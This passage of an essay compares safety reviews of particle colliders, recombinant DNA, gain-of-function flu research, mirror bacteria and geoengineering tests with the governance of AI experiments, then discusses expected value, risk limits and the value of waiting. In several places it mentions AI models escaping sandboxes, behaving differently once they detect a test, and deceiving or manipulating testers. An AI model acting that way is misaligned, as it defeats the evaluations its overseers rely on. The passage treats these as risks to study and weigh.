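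The argument is weaker for strangelets, because two beams meeting head-on in a collider can leave a strangelet nearly at rest, whereas one that a cosmic ray made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it could do any harm. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz tried to address this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space, where some strangelets would end up moving slowly. New stars would sweep these up and explode, and astronomers see too few stellar explosions for that to happen often. The three physicists concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt", but admitted that somebody could always invent a special hypothesis to escape their argument. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined such hypotheses,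 for example that a strangelet might last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before it reached a star.

The same problem arose with black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European particle-physics laboratory CERN was finishing near Geneva in 2008. Wilczek had argued that colliders could not make black holes, but in some newer theories with extra dimensions of space, they could. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once through *Hawking radiation*, which nobody had yet observed directly. CERN therefore needed a safety argument that would hold even if the black holes did not evaporate.

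In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues estimated that cosmic rays had already caused collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. Any fast, uncharged black holes produced in these collisions might pass through either body, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. If such black holes grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see such stars.

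### Who judged the risk, and against what limit?

Kent found basic errors in how the physicists reasoned about risk, though he did not dispute the theoretical case for RHIC's safety. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that limits as weak as about one chance in 10,000 of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the remark and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They argued in their defence that a worst-case limit means little, because someone willing to assume bad enough physics can make any limit disappear. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new government approval for the experiment based on the revised review.

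Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had calculated that the chance of a rapid catastrophe over RHIC's ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Multiplying that bound by the six billion people then alive gives up to 120 expected deaths. Kent stresses that this is an upper bound and that the true risk may well be zero. But an upper bound is reassuring by itself only if people would knowingly accept a risk that high, and Kent thinks no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called the multiplication "absurd".

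Kent also compared the colliders with British rules for radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, roughly two million times stricter than the figure from Dar and colleagues. Kent concedes that the benefits of the research might justify a looser limit. He proposes agreeing on the limit well before any risky experiment and including experts who have no stake in it.

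Many of the reviewers had a stake in the experiments. None of the four RHIC reviewers listed Brookhaven as their employer, but one of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment planned for the collider. CERN's management commissioned the 2008 review, and four of its five authors worked at CERN. The American judge Richard Posner argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that a federal board should review such experiments and weigh their costs against their benefits. The physicist Francesco Calogero warned that reviews designed to reassure people would eventually leave all scientists without credibility on questions of risk. In 2000 he proposed that a "red team" argue that the experiment is dangerous while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. The teams would criticise each other's work over several rounds.

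The physicists did worst at multiplying the probability of disaster by the number of people at risk and at saying how many expected deaths are too many. Neither task requires knowledge of strangelets. Outsiders still could not simply have replaced the physicists, because few people who don't work on colliders can check a calculation about strangelets.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the authors of CERN's review, once spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident in a chain of human reasoning. Ord and colleagues turned this suspicion into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

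P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety review gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this chance is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000.

| | Chance of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Contribution to the total |
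|---|---|---|---|
| **The argument is sound** | 0.999 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |
| **The argument is flawed** | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The strangelet argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of error overall. Errors can be in the calculation, the model (as at Castle Bravo) or the underlying theory. In the 19th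 century Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.

In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it is. Even if collisions did destroy planets, anyone around to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

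Their correction gave a lower limit than the one Dar and colleagues had published, so a flaw in a safety argument does not always mean there is more danger. The formula's weakest point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because nobody knows how to estimate it. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the burden of proof remains on those who want to proceed. If people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The safety review offered no argument for a figure that low.

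Ord and colleagues reject the possible objection that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept the stated risk of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

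The practical remedy is to have several arguments that would not all fail for the same reason. CERN's safety case did this. If black holes do not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped any that cosmic rays made, and the Earth has survived. If they lose their charge, the survival of dense stars still limits how dangerous they could be. Two independent arguments, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, have only a one in a million chance of both being flawed. Real arguments usually share some assumptions, so the gain is smaller.

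### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The formula applies to any safety argument, including one for an AI experiment. Suppose a team estimates a one in a million chance that a model will escape its sandbox. If there is a one in 100 chance that the sandbox is misconfigured, and a one in ten chance of escape in that case, the overall risk is about one in 1,000. The formula matters much less when the estimated risk is already high, because it would barely change an estimate of 10%. Huw Price observes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so their concerns can't be dismissed on the grounds that the chance is negligible.

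The physicists had a theory they could trust under the relevant conditions. Bethe noted that the particles around an exploding bomb have lower energies than those physicists normally used in the laboratory, and that extrapolating to higher energies would have required much more caution. AI researchers must extrapolate in the harder direction, from systems they have tested to ones that may be more capable than people. They have no equation that compares gains with losses, so they cannot show that a system is safe while assuming the worst at every step.

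They also have no equivalent of the evidence from stars or cosmic rays, because there are no natural examples of machines more capable than humans. Measuring nitrogen doesn't change how it reacts, but some models behave differently once they detect a test, so tests of weaker models are a poor substitute.

Häggström likens the closing caveat in the 1946 report to one OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model in 2023. The company judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that the risks needed further research. Both groups admitted uncertainty, but the physicists had a general argument that covered every temperature, while OpenAI had test results for one model. The next model would need new tests, which might have different results.

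## What happened when biologists and climate researchers deliberated first?

The physicists could take reassurance from calculations because they trusted the theory behind them. Biologists and climate researchers had no comparable theory, so they debated whether to pause, which precautions would be enough and who should have a say. The results were very different in four well-known cases.

### Recombinant DNA

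In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make *recombinant DNA* by cutting a piece of DNA out of one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. Other biologists worried about creating bacteria that could resist antibiotics or make toxins.

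In July 1974 a US National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying kinds of experiment until an international meeting could discuss them. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. All five organisers named in Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* were biologists. So were most of the roughly 140 participants, though a few lawyers and some journalists also attended.

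Participants at the Asilomar Conference admitted in their *Summary Statement* (1975) that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", but they agreed that most of the work should resume, with containment matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The lowest of four levels, which covered experiments such as joining DNA from bacteria that swap genes in nature, required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. The highest level required airlocks, exit showers and filters on the exhaust air. Experiments with DNA from mammals required the second-highest level because the DNA might contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

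These physical barriers work only if people follow the rules, so the participants added a biological one. The riskier experiments would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and researchers would have to test this weakness rigorously first. The participants also wanted some experiments deferred, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with genes for toxins. They wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and proposed annual workshops to reassess the risks.

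The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) modeled its 1976 guidelines on the Asilomar recommendations. Over the next few years, experiments showed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the gut and that the feared DNA combinations were less dangerous than expected. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most recombinant-DNA experiments needed only light precautions. The guidelines are still in effect, but the NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards but remove red tape for low-risk research.

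No outbreak has been traced to recombinant DNA. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. The safety record alone can't show whether he was right, because good containment would have prevented outbreaks even if the bacteria were dangerous. The later experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that most of the danger never existed. But nobody had done those experiments in 1974, and the pause delayed the affected research by less than a year.

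Other critics objected to who had made the decision. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, making public policy in private. Many of the scientists also had an interest in the outcome because they wanted to do the experiments. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This probably helped the participants agree within four days, but it left those questions without a comparable forum.

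In one city, Cambridge, Massachusetts, outsiders had a say. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of residents to examine them. After months of hearings, the residents recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The scientists had reached a similar conclusion, which suggests that lay people can judge such a question if they have enough time and access to experts.

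### Viruses made more transmissible

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism a new ability. Most of it is harmless, but some virologists have used it to make dangerous viruses spread more easily, hoping to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. By the early 2010s, H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, although researchers disputed how many mild cases went uncounted. The virus rarely passes from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had passed the virus through a series of ferrets until it spread between them naturally. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had similar results with a modified virus (Doherty and Thomas, 2012, *Dangerous for ferrets*). Ferrets are the standard animal model for human flu, so many scientists feared that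 an accident, or someone copying the method, could start a pandemic.

The main deliberation began only after both teams had made their viruses. An American biosecurity advisory board reviewed their papers before publication. It first asked the teams to leave out key details, then accepted revised versions in 2012. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS while it reviewed the risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) argued in *Moratorium on research intended to create novel potential pandemic pathogens* that the pause should last until there was a rigorous, objective and credible way to assess the risk.

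The case against the research rested on two conditions of the Nuremberg Code. There must be no other way to get the experiment's benefits, and the risk should not exceed the importance of the problem. The judges at Nuremberg were protecting experimental subjects, but Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that such principles apply with even more force when an experiment endangers the public.

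They based their risk estimate on the rate of worker infections in American high-containment laboratories, about two per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have almost a 20% chance of at least one infection. In models, an accidental flu infection has a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak. Multiplied together, these figures give the programme roughly a 1% to 11% chance of starting an outbreak within the decade. The estimate assumes that past accidents, mostly with other germs, are a fair guide, that every laboratory meets American standards, and that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread among people like pandemic flu.

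Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), disputed almost every step. The table compares the two estimates for a single laboratory.

| | Lipsitch and Galvani | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance per year that a worker is infected** | 2 in 1,000 | less than 1 in a million |
| **Chance that the infection then spreads** | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| **Average wait for an outbreak** | about 800 to 10,000 years | more than 33 billion years |

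Fouchier pointed out that none of the recorded infections behind the American figure involved a virus. In Rotterdam, staff handled the viruses through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets, and always worked in pairs when handling animals. Fouchier assumed that these measures made an infection at least ten times less likely, then lowered his estimate further for vaccination and antiviral drugs. He also assumed that if a worker did become infected, vaccination and treatment would cut the virus they shed a hundredfold, and quarantine would cut the chance of spread by another factor of a hundred. Finally, he halved the estimate because the virus was adapted to ferrets rather than people.

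The tenfold reduction and the two reductions of a hundredfold each together lower the estimated risk by a factor of 100,000. Without them, Fouchier's 33 billion years would fall to about 330,000 years. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the tenfold figure arbitrary and estimated that vaccines and drugs would make an infected person only five to eight times less infectious. They also accused Fouchier of double counting, since many of the workers in the historical record had already had vaccines or prompt treatment. The precautions in Rotterdam would not help if the virus left the building. In three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was safe.

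Lipsitch and Inglesby made the stronger argument, although they agreed that a fair assessment should give some credit for better equipment. As with the colliders, even a small chance of a serious mistake in the calculation matters far more than a figure like 33 billion years.

Fouchier's argument about ferrets also cast doubt on the experiments' benefits. If the altered viruses would spread poorly among people, the experiments were safer but revealed less about which natural viruses could cause a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered exceptionally high, but health officials who used the same mutations as warning signs would be responding to a harmless strain three times out of four. Fouchier thought ferrets could still teach scientists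 how flu spreads through the air, provided they checked the results before applying them to people. CDC scientists had also used such mutations to decide when to send teams to investigate outbreaks in Cambodia, though nobody knew whether this had improved their decisions.

Lipsitch and Galvani listed safer ways to study the problem, including computer models, tests on single proteins, viruses that cannot reproduce, and seasonal flu strains to which people already have some immunity. They conceded that a full understanding of transmission would eventually require experiments with whole viruses. So whether the research passes the Nuremberg test depends on what the alternatives are supposed to achieve. Under the federal rules of the time, the test was whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question, whereas Lipsitch and Galvani asked whether one could bring the same public-health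 benefit. Making H5N1 airborne may be the only way to learn exactly which mutations allow it to spread through the air, but a government can reduce flu deaths in several other ways, such as developing a vaccine that works against every strain. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticised the 2017 rules for overlooking this kind of alternative.

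Those rules ended the funding pause after three years. They let a government committee review proposals case by case, but did not settle how much risk was acceptable, and the argument resumed after the Covid-19 pandemic. A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines passed without a new policy.

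The replacement, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bars federal agencies from funding research likely to make a germ more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread more easily or evade vaccines, if the result could seriously harm society. A single independent body will examine borderline proposals, within 90 days if possible. Scientists whose work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The ban does not yet cover privately funded research.

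The suspension lifts once agencies have issued guidance and the independent body exists, but the date is less clear. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 120 days to publish their guidance (mid-November 2026), while the policy itself allows 180 days (mid-January 2027). In September, the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported that 40 projects remained on hold (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

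Scientists on both sides of the debate have criticised the new policy. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could be either too lax or too strict.

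### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed units and their DNA from right-handed ones. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems often recognise germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect one, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with nothing to stop it.

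Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might be able to in ten to 30 years. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, and some had themselves hoped to build mirror cells. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Unlike the participants at Asilomar, they did not think weakening the bacteria would make the work safe enough. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

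In February 2025, many participants at an anniversary conference at Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life, and scientists discussed the problem again that year in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. No government had yet banned the research by law as of September 2026, according to 虎嗅网, so a private laboratory in the United States could still try to create them.

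The biologist John Glass said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. To produce large ones cheaply, chemists would like a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome is harmless by itself, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror bacterium. Scientists who agree that creating the bacterium is a bad idea still disagree about whether to stop before the ribosome and whether a ban is premature.

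The warning also rests on reasoning rather than experiment, and nobody can test the most important part of it without making the organism. That weakens the evidence, but it is also the reason to deliberate first. The scientists who had hoped to build mirror cells were arguing against their own research, which makes their judgement more credible than that of researchers who declare their own work safe. However, the goal they gave up was still distant, and stopping would have been harder a year before success.

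### Outdoor tests of solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting more sunlight into space, for example by spreading fine particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. In 2010 British research councils funded a project called SPICE to study the idea. The team planned to fly a balloon on a one-kilometre hose and spray about 150 litres of water, to learn how a much longer hose would behave. The water could hardly hurt anyone, but opponents feared the test might create pressure to use the technology and an excuse not to cut emissions.

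The councils put a *stage gate* in front of the test, so that it could not go ahead until the team had met set conditions. A panel of atmospheric scientists, engineers and social scientists, with an adviser to an environmental group, examined whether the team had:

- identified the main risks and made them acceptable;
- complied with the relevant regulations;
- planned how to explain the purpose of the project clearly;
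- described future uses and effects, and arranged to review them as knowledge improved;
- found ways to learn what the public and other interested groups thought.

In June 2011 the panel decided that the team had met the first two conditions but needed to do more on the other three. The councils postponed the flight, and environmental groups campaigned against it. In public workshops about the project, nearly all the participants were willing to let the test proceed, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. A dispute then arose over a patent application that people connected with the project had made before it began. The team cancelled the flight in May 2012.

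The team's leader attributed the withdrawal to the patent and the lack of rules for such experiments. The stage gate did create the delay during which these problems became acute, but the team could have met its conditions. *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a summary of the impact of the research behind the stage gate, therefore oversimplifies when it credits the framework with the withdrawal.

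Researchers at Harvard planned a more direct test, SCoPEx, in which a balloon about 20 kilometres up would release up to two kilograms of mineral dust and measure how it behaved. The amount was tiny compared with ordinary air pollution. Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee in 2019, after years of planning. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them. The committee advised postponing even this flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that the project had ended.

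Some opponents thought the committee was too close to Harvard, while supporters of the research complained that deliberation had blocked a harmless experiment that could have shown the technology was a bad idea. The delay also did not stop less careful people. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, with no scientific review, and sold "cooling credits" to pay for more flights. Mexico responded by announcing a ban. In 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, announced funding for new small outdoor experiments and promised consultation and independent oversight before each one.

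### How the four cases compare with AI

| | When deliberation came | Who could run the experiment | Money and rivalry | What would end the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | After the first experiments, before the method spread | A few laboratories, soon hundreds | Academic rivalry; almost no industry yet | An international meeting within a year |
| **Transmissible viruses** | Mostly after the two main studies | A small number of specialist laboratories | Grants and careers | A new policy, in 2014 and again in 2025 |
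| **Mirror bacteria** | Probably a decade or more ahead | Nobody yet | Little, except for mirror molecules | Compelling evidence of safety |
| **Geoengineering tests** | Before each test, but after much of the planning | Anyone with a suitable balloon | A patent dispute, later start-ups | Five conditions for SPICE; consultation for SCoPEx |

Deliberation was easiest when it came early. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had no finished experiment to defend, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka already had papers to publish. It was also easier when few people could do the experiments. When Berg's committee made its request in 1974, it had to persuade only a small community whose members mostly knew one another. An end condition helped only if somebody had both the means and a reason to meet it. Berg's committee had a meeting to organise and colleagues impatient to get back to work, while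 the SCoPEx team had an open-ended task and no date by which its advisory committee had to accept the result.

These features apply to some AI research more than others. Deliberation about systems far stronger than today's could still come before anyone builds them, as with mirror bacteria, but for many existing kinds of experiment it would come as late as it did for the flu studies. Few organisations can afford to train the largest models, so an agreement among them is conceivable. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, far more people can experiment on it, which makes the situation more like that of the balloons.

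AI differs most from these earlier cases in its commercial competition. In 1974 hardly anyone was selling products made with recombinant DNA, and a biologist who paused risked losing a discovery to a competitor. An AI company that pauses risks losing customers and investors as well, and its staff may believe that a less careful rival will take its place. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers, but the leading companies did not stop. The letter asked laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules but did not specify what they would have to show before resuming.

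## How should a risk that can be taken only once be weighed?

The virologists who argued over altered flu viruses never agreed on how much risk was too much. Economists and philosophers have methods for this kind of question, but most of the methods work best for risks that people take many times.

The usual starting point is *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An insurance company can rely on expected value because it sells thousands of policies, and the good and bad years average out. Someone who takes a risk once gets a single outcome, which may be far from the average.

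### When the loss is total

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to lift and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but would carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse, and an expected-value calculation also favors refusing.

Expected-value calculations are harder to trust when the probability is tiny and everyone could die. If a new AI model has a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Häggström calls that "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", but he declines to condemn the release on that basis alone. He is wary because the reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly cost. If the stakes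 are large enough, they outweigh everything else in the calculation, however small the probability.

The expected loss is much larger if future people are counted. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on this planet, which means the same one in a million chance amounts to ten billion expected deaths. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, give trillions of expected deaths even for a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe (a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war), so anyone who took the figures literally could never leave the house. He therefore gives the 8,000 expected deaths serious weight but doesn't think they settle the question.

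Expected value can also make a ruinous gamble look attractive. A gambler might repeatedly bet everything on a 60% chance of doubling the money. Each bet returns 1.2 times the stake on average, so after ten bets the expected fortune is 6.2 times the original. But the chance of having any money left is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The average is high only because ten straight wins, though rare, multiply the stake by 1,024. A sensible gambler keeps some money in reserve, but humanity can't do that when the gamble risks extinction, so the probability of ruin matters in its own right, whatever the expected value.

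### How high a chance of disaster?

One response is to set a limit on that probability. In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, called such a limit the *Faust parameter*, after the scholar of legend who sold his soul for knowledge. It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, admitted that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

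Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest chance of extinction at which someone would still let AI development continue. The difference matters because a person might accept a 2% risk in return for a true theory of quantum gravity and an explanation of what came before the Big Bang, but none for a slightly better chatbot. Most AI experiments offer a tiny fraction of the benefit Aaronson had in mind, so even someone who shares his limit should allow each of them only a tiny fraction of the risk.

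Another reason not to apply the limit to one release at a time is that if 2% is acceptable for one model, it would seem acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's model. Over 35 such releases, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or 51%. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry only about 0.06%. The arithmetic is the same for smaller disasters. A laboratory that runs 1,000 hacking tests, each with a one in 1,000 chance that the model escapes its sandbox, has a 63% chance of at least one escape.

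These sums assume that the risks are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose the 2% is the chance that everyone is wrong about some basic fact, and that the first release would reveal the mistake. Surviving that release would then show that the later ones were safe too, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, so the risk per release may rise. Either way, the limit has to cover the whole series of experiments. A committee that judged each one separately could approve all 35 without noticing the total risk. No single company could keep that total down if its competitors were adding to it.

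A limit is also useless unless somebody estimates the risk. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed that companies building superintelligence calculate a *Compton constant*, the probability that people will lose control of it. Tegmark said it's not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he calculated the danger at 90%. He wants several companies to agree on a standard method, because a shared result would create political pressure to act on it.

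The name "Compton constant" is unfortunate, because no known calculation produced the "three in a million" attributed to Arthur Compton before the Trinity test. The quantity also isn't constant, since it depends on the system and on the safety methods of the day. Requiring companies to estimate it would still be useful if they also had to publish their assumptions. Critics could challenge Fouchier's estimate of 33 billion years between outbreaks in detail only because he had set out each step. If the assumptions weren't published, a company could pick a reassuring figure and nobody could tell how it got there.

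People also mean different things by such numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that a researcher who gives a 10% chance of doom may be expressing enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane or take a medicine with those odds. An airline's accident rate comes from millions of flights, but there is no such record for superintelligence. Someone who must decide today still has reason to consider the 10%, because nothing better is available. But an estimate that mostly reflects ignorance can change a great deal as people learn more, which may be a reason to put off the decision.

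### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out how much the chance to learn should count in an irreversible decision, such as developing a natural area. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. A government that leaves a wild valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but if it builds the dam now, it can't get the valley back. Keeping both choices open is worth something if people may learn more about the valley or the demand for electricity in the meantime.

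Waiting can have an *option value*, which economists often call *quasi-option value* to distinguish it from a related idea. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If people could cheaply remove a dam, for example, they could build it to find out whether it was worthwhile instead of waiting.

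Suppose an AI experiment has a 90% chance of gaining 100 units of value and a 10% chance of losing 800, and that delaying it by a year loses 5.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| **Run it now** | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 | 10 |
| **Wait, and learn which case holds** | 0.9 × 100 − 5 | 85 |
| **Wait for a test that detects danger half the time** | 0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 800 − 5 | 45 |
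| **Wait, learn nothing, then run it** | 10 − 5 | 5 |

A team that waits to learn which case holds can cancel the experiment in the bad case, giving up 5 to avoid an expected loss of 80. A simple cost-benefit analysis leaves out this option and favors running the experiment today, because an expected gain of 10 is better than nothing. Waiting is better even if the team has no special fear of losses.

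In this example, waiting is worthwhile even with a weak test, as long as the test detects more than one in 16 dangerous cases. False alarms reduce the benefit, but waiting would still be worth 27 if the test that finds half the dangerous cases also stopped a fifth of the safe ones.

If the team learns nothing, waiting wastes 5. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whatever the developers did, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. Some information about AI arrives this way, for instance when another laboratory publishes a new way to detect deception. But a team can't rely on this, and a pause in which nobody does the relevant research has no option value.

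Häggström objects that a test is informative only if the model lacks the ability or the inclination to deceive the testers, which is part of what they are trying to find out. If every dangerous model passed, the bottom row of the table would apply. Testing can also be dangerous, because the testers have to run the model and it might be able to manipulate them. In the example, a 1% chance that testing a dangerous model causes the full loss would lower the expected value by only 0.8, so the test would still be well worth doing. If testing were nearly as dangerous as the experiment, most of the advantage of waiting would disappear.

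Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models researchers who keep improving a finished system and test it each time they have cut its risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk, so a very dangerous system fails repeatedly, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan in this model is to launch soon if the tests go well and hold back if they don't, rather than to fix a date in advance. Bostrom adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

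### Precaution and the cost of delay

The *precautionary principle* is an older answer to the same problem, and the name covers at least two rules. The weak rule, from the Rio Declaration that governments adopted in 1992, is that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong rule, from the Wingspread statement, puts the burden of proof on the people who propose a risky activity. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, quotes both.

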